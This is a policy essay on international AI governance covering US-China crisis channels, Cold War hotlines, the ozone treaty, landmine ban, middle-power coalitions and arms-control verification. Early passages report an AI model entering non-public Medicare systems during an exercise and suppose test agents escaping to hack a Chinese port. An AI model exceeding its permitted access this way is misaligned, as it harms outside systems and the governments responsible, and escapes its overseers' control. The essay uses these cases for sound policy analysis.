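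A government office sends the message on a crisis channel, but the company that runs the model usually has the facts. Most reporting deadlines in American state laws are days long, which is too slow for a crisis. A government also needs to know about incidents abroad. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government of Australia, an American ally, did not hear of it until September.

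A useful message includes when the incident began, which systems it affects, whether it is continuing and what the sender is doing to stop it. It also gives the receiver something to check, such as the network addresses the agents use. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Network addresses qualify because a defender can block them without learning how the model works.

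A government may still have reasons to stay silent. To warn a rival, the government has to admit a failure, and the warning may expose a company to lawsuits and can reveal what the model can do. If intelligence officers learned of the incident by spying on the company or the victim, a warning could also expose their source. The government may also stay silent because the intrusion is a real attack.

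### An example: agents in a Chinese port

Suppose an American company is testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, and some of them escape and break into the computers that schedule cranes at a Chinese port. The port's engineers see an intrusion from American servers. Ports would matter in a war over Taiwan, so the engineers could take the intrusion for the start of an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that countries could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation.

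The company notices at 5 a.m. and tells the US government, which sends a message at 7 a.m. with the agents' addresses and a promise that the company will shut the agents down by 8 a.m. The port's engineers compare the addresses with their own records, then check whether the activity stops on time.

Whether Chinese officials should believe the warning depends on how often an attacker would send the same one as a cover story. Suppose that, of 100 such intrusions, 80 would be accidents and 20 would be attacks. The US government would send a genuine warning in 72 of the accidents and a false one in six of the attacks. It would give up its access to the port to make the story convincing in only one of those six attacks. Suppose also that after a genuine accident the company always stops its agents as promised.

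| What Chinese officials see | Accidents | Attacks | Chance that it is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the intrusion | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| A warning | 72 | 6 | 8% |
| A warning, and the intrusion stops on time | 72 | 1 | 1% |
| No warning | 8 | 14 | 64% |

The promise to stop does most to reassure them, because an attacker would have to sacrifice something to keep it.

The last row shows a danger in having a channel. Once Chinese officials expect a warning after an accident, silence raises their estimate of the chance of an attack from 20 to 64 percent. But the company may not have noticed the accident, as has happened at OpenAI. The port's government should therefore be able to ask through the channel, "Is this yours?", and should accept "we don't know yet" as a first answer.

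If a Chinese agent broke into an American port, US officials might start out more suspicious, because Bessent already says attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models. A warning would then need stronger evidence to have the same effect.

Governments do not need to handle every case. After the September incidents, OpenAI called for secure channels between governments and the operators of critical infrastructure worldwide, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Engineers at the port and the company could work together to block the agents before diplomats had time to respond.

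### The 1963 hotline

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people compare the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The real hotline was a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, not a telephone. It followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took roughly half a day to reach President Kennedy. The two countries agreed to set up the link in June 1963, and it opened on 30 August. They chose text because leaders could read it carefully and interpreters were less likely to make a mistake under pressure.

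The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what the Israeli and American governments both called a mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. Two days later, Moscow also used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting.

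Users of the hotline between Washington and Moscow did not have to define an incident, because a head of government decided when to write. An AI channel that relied on a president to do this would be much slower than the AI agents it was meant to deal with. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add centres whose permanent staff exchange routine notices about missile tests and arms agreements in a fixed format. Those centres are a better model for AI warnings, because their staff do not need a leader's attention for each message and regular traffic shows that the line works.

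### Rules for ships at sea

In May 1967 Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Crews on both sides also often aimed guns at each other and flew low over each other's ships. The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement, signed in May 1972, which required captains to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks. It did not limit the size of the fleets or where they could sail.

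Naval officers met every year to review the incidents each side had recorded. They kept the meetings technical and mostly out of the news, and continued them after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Serious incidents became less common. But the agreement could not settle a dispute over whether American warships had the right to pass through Soviet coastal waters. Because the Soviet Union rejected that right, its ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in February 1988.

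A similar AI agreement would set rules of conduct in addition to warnings. *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, in The Jerusalem Post, describes proposals to put nuclear systems off limits and require human control over consequential cyberattacks. Such rules would be harder to apply than rules at sea because an engineer often cannot tell who is behind an intrusion, whereas a captain can see the other ship's flag. Testers from both countries could still review recorded incidents each year.

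### Five months after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden. On 26 September, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It took effect a month later, and both the United States and China have since joined.

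The convention settles most of the questions that the AI channel leaves open. A country must give notice "forthwith" if an accident releases radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. It reports the time, place and likely cause, and the weather and other information neighbours need to predict where the material will go. It can warn them directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries may report accidents with nuclear weapons but do not have to.

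The speed of the negotiations supports the view that a disaster can make governments accept duties they had avoided. But the convention has no penalty for failing to report an accident. In autumn 2017, instruments across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear site, but Russia denied responsibility and no country ever reported an accident.

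Neighbouring countries could at least detect the ruthenium themselves, but an AI agent that copies files and deletes its traces may leave nothing to find. An AI notification rule therefore depends much more on companies keeping good records and reporting incidents to their own governments.

### When China did not answer

China has repeatedly declined to talk during a crisis. After American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's calls for a week. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island in April 2001, US officials spent hours trying to reach anyone senior in Beijing. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008, but in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister would not take a call from his American counterpart.

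China has also cancelled talks in protest. In August 2022 it called off several military meetings over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, including the maritime forum that met again in Shanghai in November 2026.

China likely has several reasons for refusing hotline calls. A Chinese officer usually needs the party leadership's approval before saying anything important, and the leadership may want time to agree on a position. Many Chinese strategists also think hotlines encourage American commanders to take risks with ships and planes near China's coast, as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver. Refusing a call makes commanders less comfortable taking those risks.

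These reasons apply less strongly to the port example, because China would be the victim and would want the agents stopped. They would apply fully if a Chinese agent broke into an American system during a dispute over Taiwan. A technical desk could answer more reliably than a general if both leaderships had authorized it in advance to exchange standard messages. This arrangement might not survive a serious political crisis, when it would matter most.

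### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the working groups and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Cold War history offers some support for this approach. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the hotline and, less than two months later, signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The two countries also agreed to their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles the day after they signed the Incidents at Sea agreement.

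The small steps did not necessarily cause the large ones, despite the timing. The missile crisis had frightened both governments, which could explain both agreements in 1963. The world's nuclear arsenals then roughly doubled before peaking in 1986, while the hotline remained in operation.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint action very difficult. A crisis channel can even make it easier for leaders to avoid joint action, because they can point to the channel when voters ask what they are doing about AI. Trump agreed to a channel in September while resisting new guardrails and keeping his stated aim of American dominance. Bessent likewise presents the military understanding as unaffected by competition.

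Nothing the two governments published in 2026 suggests that they were close to a binding limit and settled for a crisis channel instead, which weakens the worry that the channel is a substitute for a limit. The realistic alternative was continued silence. A channel is better than that even if it leads to no further agreement, because it could prevent a war over an accident.

A crisis channel could also make later agreements easier if officials use it for more than emergencies. Trust matters in the two-country game with a shared danger, and prompt, accurate warnings would show that the government sending them takes AI accidents seriously, though it would take some form of inspection to show that it was holding back its developers. An exchange of testing methods, which Bessent expects, would help more, because governments cannot agree to limit a dangerous ability before they agree how to measure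 it.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could use the meeting to publish a one-page procedure that names the office on each side, gives two or three examples of reportable incidents and sets a time limit for a first reply. The operators of the 1963 hotline sent each other test messages every hour. Even a weekly test of the AI channel would soon show whether both sides were answering.

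## Agreements that begin without every major power

Countries that want limits on AI could wait for the United States and China to accept them, or make their own agreement and try to bring both countries in later. The ozone treaty of 1987 and the landmine ban of 1997 both began without some important countries. Every country eventually joined the ozone treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, which has begun to lose members.

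### How an agreement can make joining pay

A country that stays outside an agreement to reduce a shared danger benefits from the added safety without sharing the burden. Economists call this free riding. An agreement can counter it by offering members money, technology or market access, and by restricting trade with outsiders. Its terms can also delay its start until enough countries have joined, so that the first ones do not bear the burden alone.

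Suppose ten countries trade with one another, and each trading partner is worth 1. Keeping a safety rule costs 3, and countries that adopt it trade only among themselves. If eight countries adopt the rule, each has seven partners and gets 7 − 3 = 4. A country that left would trade only with the two outsiders and get 2, so it stays. If only four adopt the rule, each gets 3 − 3 = 0 and could get 6 by leaving to trade with the six outsiders. The agreement should therefore take effect only once eight countries have joined.

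Now suppose that two of the ten countries are giants, each worth as much as four ordinary trading partners, and both stay out. A member of the club of eight still gets 4, but it would get 8 by leaving to trade with the giants, so the club falls apart. A coalition on AI that excluded the United States and China would face much the same problem. It could survive by restricting only a small part of its trade with them, or by controlling something they need.

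### How a deregulating government came to back the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled most refrigerators and propelled the spray from aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks radiation that causes skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, called the theory speculative. Americans still cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most aerosols.

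European governments refused to follow the United States in restricting CFCs. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, explains that Britain earned foreign currency from exporting CFCs and that its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, a major producer. The United States was therefore in the position on ozone that the EU is now in on AI, with stricter rules at home and little success in getting others to adopt them.

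President Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 promising less regulation, and his administration at first did little about CFCs. In 1985, scientists reported a huge loss of ozone over Antarctica. DuPont changed its position in 1986 and supported an international limit. Its reasons remain unclear, but Sunstein points out that CFCs were not especially profitable and that American companies expected to beat foreign rivals at making substitutes.

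The companies also faced the threat of regulation at home. Officials expected that, without a treaty, courts would force the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict CFCs in the United States alone, according to the National Security Archive (2024). A treaty would at least bind the companies' foreign competitors too.

Reagan's cabinet was divided. The State Department and the EPA wanted to halve CFC use, while Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and the White House budget office fought to weaken the proposal. In May 1987 the president's economic advisers, who had begun as sceptics, compared the costs and benefits. Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*, gave their estimates:

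| Step | American deaths from skin cancer avoided | Value of those lives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, then a 20 percent cut | 992,900 | $1,328 billion | At most $13 billion |
| Further 30 percent cut | 78,700 | $106 billion | No figure, but "economically justified" |

The benefits of the first step were about 100 times its cost. The calculation inflated the benefits by assuming that people would not protect themselves better from the sun, but it also left out cataracts and nonfatal cancers. The margin was so wide that the benefits would have exceeded the cost even if the calculation contained large errors.

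In June, Reagan sided with the State Department on every disputed point. The National Security Archive calls his reasons "something of a mystery". Secretary of State George Shultz lobbied hard behind the scenes, the economists' estimate probably helped, and the Senate had voted 80 to 2 for strong action.

Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had, which means it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Reagan had to be persuaded that this particular rule was worth far more to Americans than it cost, but he did not have to give up his dislike of regulation.

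### Trade rules, money and tighter limits

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) froze members' use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then required cuts of 20 percent from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. It could take effect only after 11 ratifications from countries or blocs that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so small users could not have started it on their own. It came into force in January 1989.

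Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year and later extended the ban to products that contained them. The treaty also discouraged exports to non-members. It defined a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to non-members would count all 100 tonnes against its limit instead of 70. Non-members could avoid the import bans if they proved they were keeping to the same limits.

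China and India stayed out at first because they wanted cheap refrigerators for their growing populations. The treaty already gave developing countries with low CFC use ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members added a fund through which rich countries paid the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 rich countries had contributed more than $2.5 billion, according to Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009).

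Members could also tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. If they could not reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting could decide, provided they represented at least half of the members' total consumption. The decision bound all members. Adding new chemicals normally required an amendment, which each country had to ratify.

| Year | What members agreed |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Halve the use of the main CFCs by 1998 |
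| 1990 | End it by 2000, and create the fund |
| 1992 | Bring the end date for rich countries forward to 1996 |
| 2007 | Phase out HCFCs, a weaker group of substitutes, faster |
| 2016 | Reduce HFCs, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

The treaty began with 46 ratifications and reached every country in 2009, according to Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

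The economist Scott Barrett thinks this design explains much of the success. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that an environmental treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require a real change in behaviour. Strengthening one often weakens another. For example, countries may refuse to join a treaty with harsh penalties, or insist on easier targets before they join.

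The Montreal Protocol managed all three. Its fund ensured that poor countries lost nothing by joining, and its trade rules would have hurt them if they stayed out. Because the cuts were permanent, companies knew the old market would not return and had a reason to invest in substitutes. Barrett reports that members never had to carry out their threat to restrict trade. Outsiders believed the threat because restricting trade would have benefited members by keeping CFC production from moving abroad.

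Barrett also concedes that the conditions were unusually good. AI lacks several of them:

- **A replacement to sell.** DuPont could replace one chemical with another. A developer whose most capable model is too dangerous to release may have nothing equally valuable to offer instead. Companies that are good at safety could still gain from a testing rule that their rivals struggle to meet.
- **An agreed estimate of the harm.** A rule costing $13 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.13 percentage points. Economists could estimate skin-cancer deaths from medical records, but no record of past AI catastrophes exists from which to estimate so small a change.
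- **The main producer's support.** In 1987 the United States was both a leading producer of CFCs and the treaty's strongest advocate. A coalition of countries that mostly import AI would be cutting off its own supply.

Government economists could still help with the second problem by publishing a range of estimates for a few specific rules, such as incident reporting or tests for cyberattack skills. They could also show how likely a disaster would have to be for each rule to be worthwhile. A president who dislikes regulation might trust such figures more if they came from his own advisers, as Reagan's did.

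### The landmine ban

The landmine ban had no trade sanctions and relied much more on shame. In 1996, consensus-based arms-control talks produced only weak limits on mines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing countries to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them. Campaigners from dozens of countries, many of whom had worked with injured civilians, helped persuade governments.

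At the final negotiations on the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo, the United States asked for a delay and an exception for Korea, where mines help defend the South. The other countries refused, and the United States did not sign. Russia and China also stayed out. The treaty took effect in March 1999, after 40 countries had ratified it.

Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and the number of countries that make them has fallen from more than 50 to about a dozen. Recorded casualties from mines and other abandoned explosives fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, though wars in Syria, Ukraine and Myanmar have since pushed them up again. The ban probably influenced some countries outside the treaty too. The United States rarely used such mines after 1991, and in 2022 it promised to keep them only for Korea. But in November 2024 it agreed to send some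 to Ukraine, a treaty member.

Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine, and several of its neighbours now feel they need mines too. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty does not provide for suspension or let a country complete its withdrawal while at war.

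A ban without the major powers can do a lot of good while its members feel safe, but they may well leave when they feel threatened. Some AI systems are likely to be more important to a country's defence than landmines are. If a coalition banned its members from using models that can hack, they would probably leave once a rival attacked them with such models. They would have much less reason to abandon a duty to test models or report accidents, because these duties would not weaken their defences.

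### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agreement that would rely on trade, as the Montreal Protocol did. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. It would certify countries and leave national regulators to deal with the companies, which would make it easier for a country with advanced developers to protect those developers' secrets. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

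Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to those countries. To keep its certificate, a country would have to write these restrictions into its law. Punishment would then be automatic, and governments would have to act together to prevent it. Normally, a government has to find the political will to punish a rule-breaker, and hopes that another government will do it instead.

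Aviation already works similarly. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that Mexico's regulator did not meet international safety standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, when the agency restored Mexico's safety rating. The airlines' lost business gave Mexico a strong reason to fix its regulator.

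The import rule is the weakest part of the plan. The Montreal Protocol's drafters also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals. Barrett notes that experts found this unworkable, and members dropped the idea. Proving that engineers had used an uncertified model to design a car would be even harder. A workable rule would cover only direct access to models and the sale of advanced chips.

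*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that it could begin with "just a few major players". But the longer report warns that if one of the largest markets later left, others might follow. In the example of the two giants, a small member would then lose more trade by staying than by leaving.

The proposal also covers only civilian AI. Middle powers, meaning countries with some influence in AI but far less than the United States or China, usually limit their own AI laws in the same way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that AI laws often exempt defence and national security, and that governments often do not publish the separate rules for those fields. A coalition could therefore build on its members' existing civilian laws, but would have to start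 almost from scratch on military AI.

### What middle powers can withhold

Interest in a middle-power coalition grew after the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*).

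In October a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the EU to outline a "Middle Power Charter" at their summit in Montreal. In *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, Tapscott (2026) wants the charter to cover AI governance as well as technological independence. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls on Britain to help advance cooperation on AI among middle powers. Malaysia has already led the creation of an AI safety network for Southeast Asia. At the Delhi summit in February, the Malaysian minister Gobind Singh Deo warned that standards without enforcement would only be "strong on paper", according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

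At the same event, the investor Jaan Tallinn argued that the leading AI countries have fewer people and less economic power than the rest of the world. He is right about the totals, since the United States and China produce a little over two-fifths of the world's output. But the rest of the world rarely acts together, and the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization and the American-led Pax Silica already compete for many of the same countries.

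Middle powers do have some things that AI developers need, though each is hard to use as a threat:

| What they have | Main holders | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing advanced chips | The Netherlands, with German optics | The machines contain American parts, so Washington can also control their export |
| Factories for the most advanced chips | Taiwan | Taiwan relies on American arms to deter China |
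| High-speed memory for AI chips | South Korea | South Korea relies on American troops and trades heavily with China |
| Sites and power for data centres | The Gulf states, Malaysia, Brazil and others | The best chips need American export licences, and companies can build elsewhere |
| Customers | The EU, Japan, India and others | Companies can delay or withhold products |

Withholding chip-making machines would also work slowly, because existing factories and chips would keep running for years. It would do little to stop a dangerous model already in training. Data centres offer even less leverage. By the UN panel's figures, countries other than the United States and China together hold only about 10 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

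A coalition can use access to its market to impose a rule on an AI developer only if complying costs the developer less than leaving. Suppose a developer earns $4 billion a year in profit from the coalition's members. It would accept a testing rule that costs $200 million a year, but it would leave rather than accept a pause that costs $15 billion. A coalition can therefore reasonably hope to get tests, incident reports and access for auditors, but it probably cannot slow the AI race by itself.

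Retaliation reduces this leverage further. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. China can also retaliate. That September the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports of the company's chips, European carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

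Larger groups can better resist a major power. When the United States broke trade rules with its 2002 steel tariffs, the EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive products, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in presidential elections. Barrett recounts that President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due. The EU had a large market and the backing of a World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling. An AI coalition would find such backing harder to get, because the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019.

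A coalition would also need a plan for sharing the losses from retaliation. If Washington punished only the Netherlands for restricting exports of chipmaking machines, the other members could compensate Dutch companies or impose tariffs of their own. Without a promise of such support, the member with the most leverage would face the greatest risk in using it.

Experts disagree about how much middle powers can achieve by cooperating. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that they cannot match the United States or China individually but can preserve some technological independence together. Gideon Rachman's *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), in The Straits Times, is more pessimistic. It argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that AI will make this worse.

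A country's ability to demand strict AI rules depends largely on what Winter-Levy and colleagues call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap or open ones. If the gap is small, a country that loses access to American models can use something nearly as good, so it is freer to demand strict rules. If the gap is large and growing, the country needs access far more, and the United States has more reason to restrict it. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider control of key supplies most valuable in the second case, but mainly as a way to keep access. A government that uses its bargaining power for that purpose may have none left to negotiate for safety.

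### The pull of the EU market

The EU can sometimes set rules for other countries without negotiating. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". A company that wants to sell to the EU's roughly 450 million people must follow EU rules, and may then apply them everywhere because maintaining two versions of a product costs more. Many governments also copied the EU's 2016 privacy law, partly so that their companies could exchange data with Europe more easily.

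The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. The Act's effect outside the EU should be strongest for rules about development, because a company will not train a separate frontier model for Europe.

Rules about products are easier to confine to Europe. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about four months after Britain and the United States. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU new models that could process images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. In both cases, people elsewhere used the products under looser rules.

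Chatham House concludes that the Brussels effect has yet to appear in AI. Many of the governments that might have copied the EU have avoided strict regulation or sought closer ties with Washington or Beijing. Europe also has few frontier AI companies, so critics accuse its policymakers of regulating an industry in which they have little at stake.

Fear of American retaliation also weakens the effect. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The AI Act's rules for the most powerful models remain in force, so the best test of European influence will be whether the EU fines an American developer that breaks them.

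### The Council of Europe convention and the US Senate

Europe has also produced a treaty on AI that countries elsewhere can join. The Council of Europe, a 46-member human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Signing alone does not make the treaty binding. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. A year after the first signatures, it still did not have five ratifications.

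Members must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but can choose how to deal with private companies. The treaty does not apply to national defence, lets governments exempt national-security work and leaves out most research. It has no trade rules and no fund, so countries have little to gain by joining or to lose by staying out. Its rule for entering into force ignores countries' importance in AI, so San Marino's ratification would count as much as that of the United States. The ozone treaty, by contrast, could not take effect without the largest users of CFCs.

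President Biden's administration signed the convention, but the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously in 1988. In 2012, however, it rejected a convention on the rights of disabled people that closely followed existing American law, when the vote of 61 to 38 in favour fell five short. The new Democratic majority would need many Republican votes to approve any AI treaty, and President Trump would have to support it.

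A president can avoid this vote by making an executive agreement, which needs no new approval from Congress if existing law lets the government carry it out. The Obama administration joined a convention on mercury pollution this way in 2013. Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as it does for many trade deals. Both routes are easier than a treaty, but a later president may be able to withdraw without asking Congress.

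Domestic law could therefore make it easier for the United States to join an international agreement. If Congress passed a federal incident-reporting law such as the FRONTIER Act, a future president could probably promise other countries that American developers would report serious accidents, without seeking 67 Senate votes. If an agreement let members adjust its technical limits by vote, as the ozone treaty does, they could also update those limits for new models without Senate approval each time.

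## Checking an agreement between rivals to limit AI

A government can't tell from a rival's laws whether the rival is secretly training a banned model, so an agreement to limit AI would need verification. Governments have tried to verify limits on nuclear and chemical weapons, but they banned biological weapons without providing for inspectors, and the results have been very different.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

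In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Advisers to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that inspectors alone could not stop countries from secretly using nuclear material for weapons. They proposed that a UN authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among countries so that no country would gain an advantage if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, their report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

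Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. In June he told the UN's atomic energy commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His version began with a survey of Soviet resources and added swift punishment for violators that no country could veto, possibly including atomic attack. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy all atomic weapons within three months, keep the veto and punish violators under their own laws. In December the commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

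*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its resources before the United States gave up anything, so Washington could have stopped there and kept both its bombs and the new intelligence. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed Soviet military secrets. Neither government wanted the plan very much. Stalin was determined to build a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, though the Soviet Union ended it with a test in August 1949.

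The order of steps would matter for an AI agreement too. If China had to list its data centres before the United States accepted any limit, the United States would gain a list of targets and could then refuse the limit. The two countries could instead exchange their lists in small batches, both handing over each batch on the same day, so that neither revealed much more than it learned.

### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

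The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, at first inspected only research reactors and small power reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then required every member without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all its nuclear material. Governments declared what they had, and inspectors measured it, sealed containers and installed cameras. But inspectors concentrated on the places governments had declared.

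IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much wider searches. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, under which governments declare more of their activities and inspectors can visit other places at short notice. Countries can choose whether to adopt it, and most have.

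Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure of the verification system that includes the Additional Protocol, although nobody can count violations that remain secret. In every kind of nuclear agreement Baker studied, governments started with weaker systems and strengthened them later, sometimes after a scandal.

Detecting a violation does not guarantee that a country will stop. In 1992 the IAEA's measurements suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

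### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. The United States had given up such weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders doubted their military value. Inspectors would have struggled to tell a weapons plant from a vaccine factory. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

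The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Many Soviet officials had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the Americans could not prove them wrong.

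In the 1990s governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American drug companies lobbied against them because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The United States rejected the draft inspection agreement in 2001.

Chemical companies had similar secrets but supported the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which does have inspectors. They had advised the negotiators for years and opened some of their plants for trial inspections. The final rules let a company cover sensitive equipment as long as it gives inspectors another way to check what they need to. Companies also had money at stake, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The American industry estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States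 stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty 74 to 26 in 1997.

Inspectors have since confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. Undeclared weapons are harder to deal with. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared chemicals, but UN investigators found that its forces used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, but none ever has, partly because the demand is an open accusation.

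AI companies may well resist inspection, as the drug companies did. They would have more reason to cooperate if they helped design an inspection method that protected their models, and if staying outside the agreement meant losing customers or chips.

### Proposals for an AI agency or treaty

UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea of an "IAEA for AI" in 2023. The same year, Ho and colleagues divided the work among four possible institutions:

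| Institution | Job | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the evidence | The UN's climate panel | Little research to assess, and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards and possibly monitor compliance | The IAEA and the UN's aviation agency | Slow standard-setting, and persuading states to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | It could spread dangerous models |
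| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to work on safety | CERN, the European physics laboratory | It needs access to companies' models |

The UN's scientific panel already does much of the commission's job. Only the governance organisation would check compliance, but the collaborative could help by offering AI access to countries that accept inspections.

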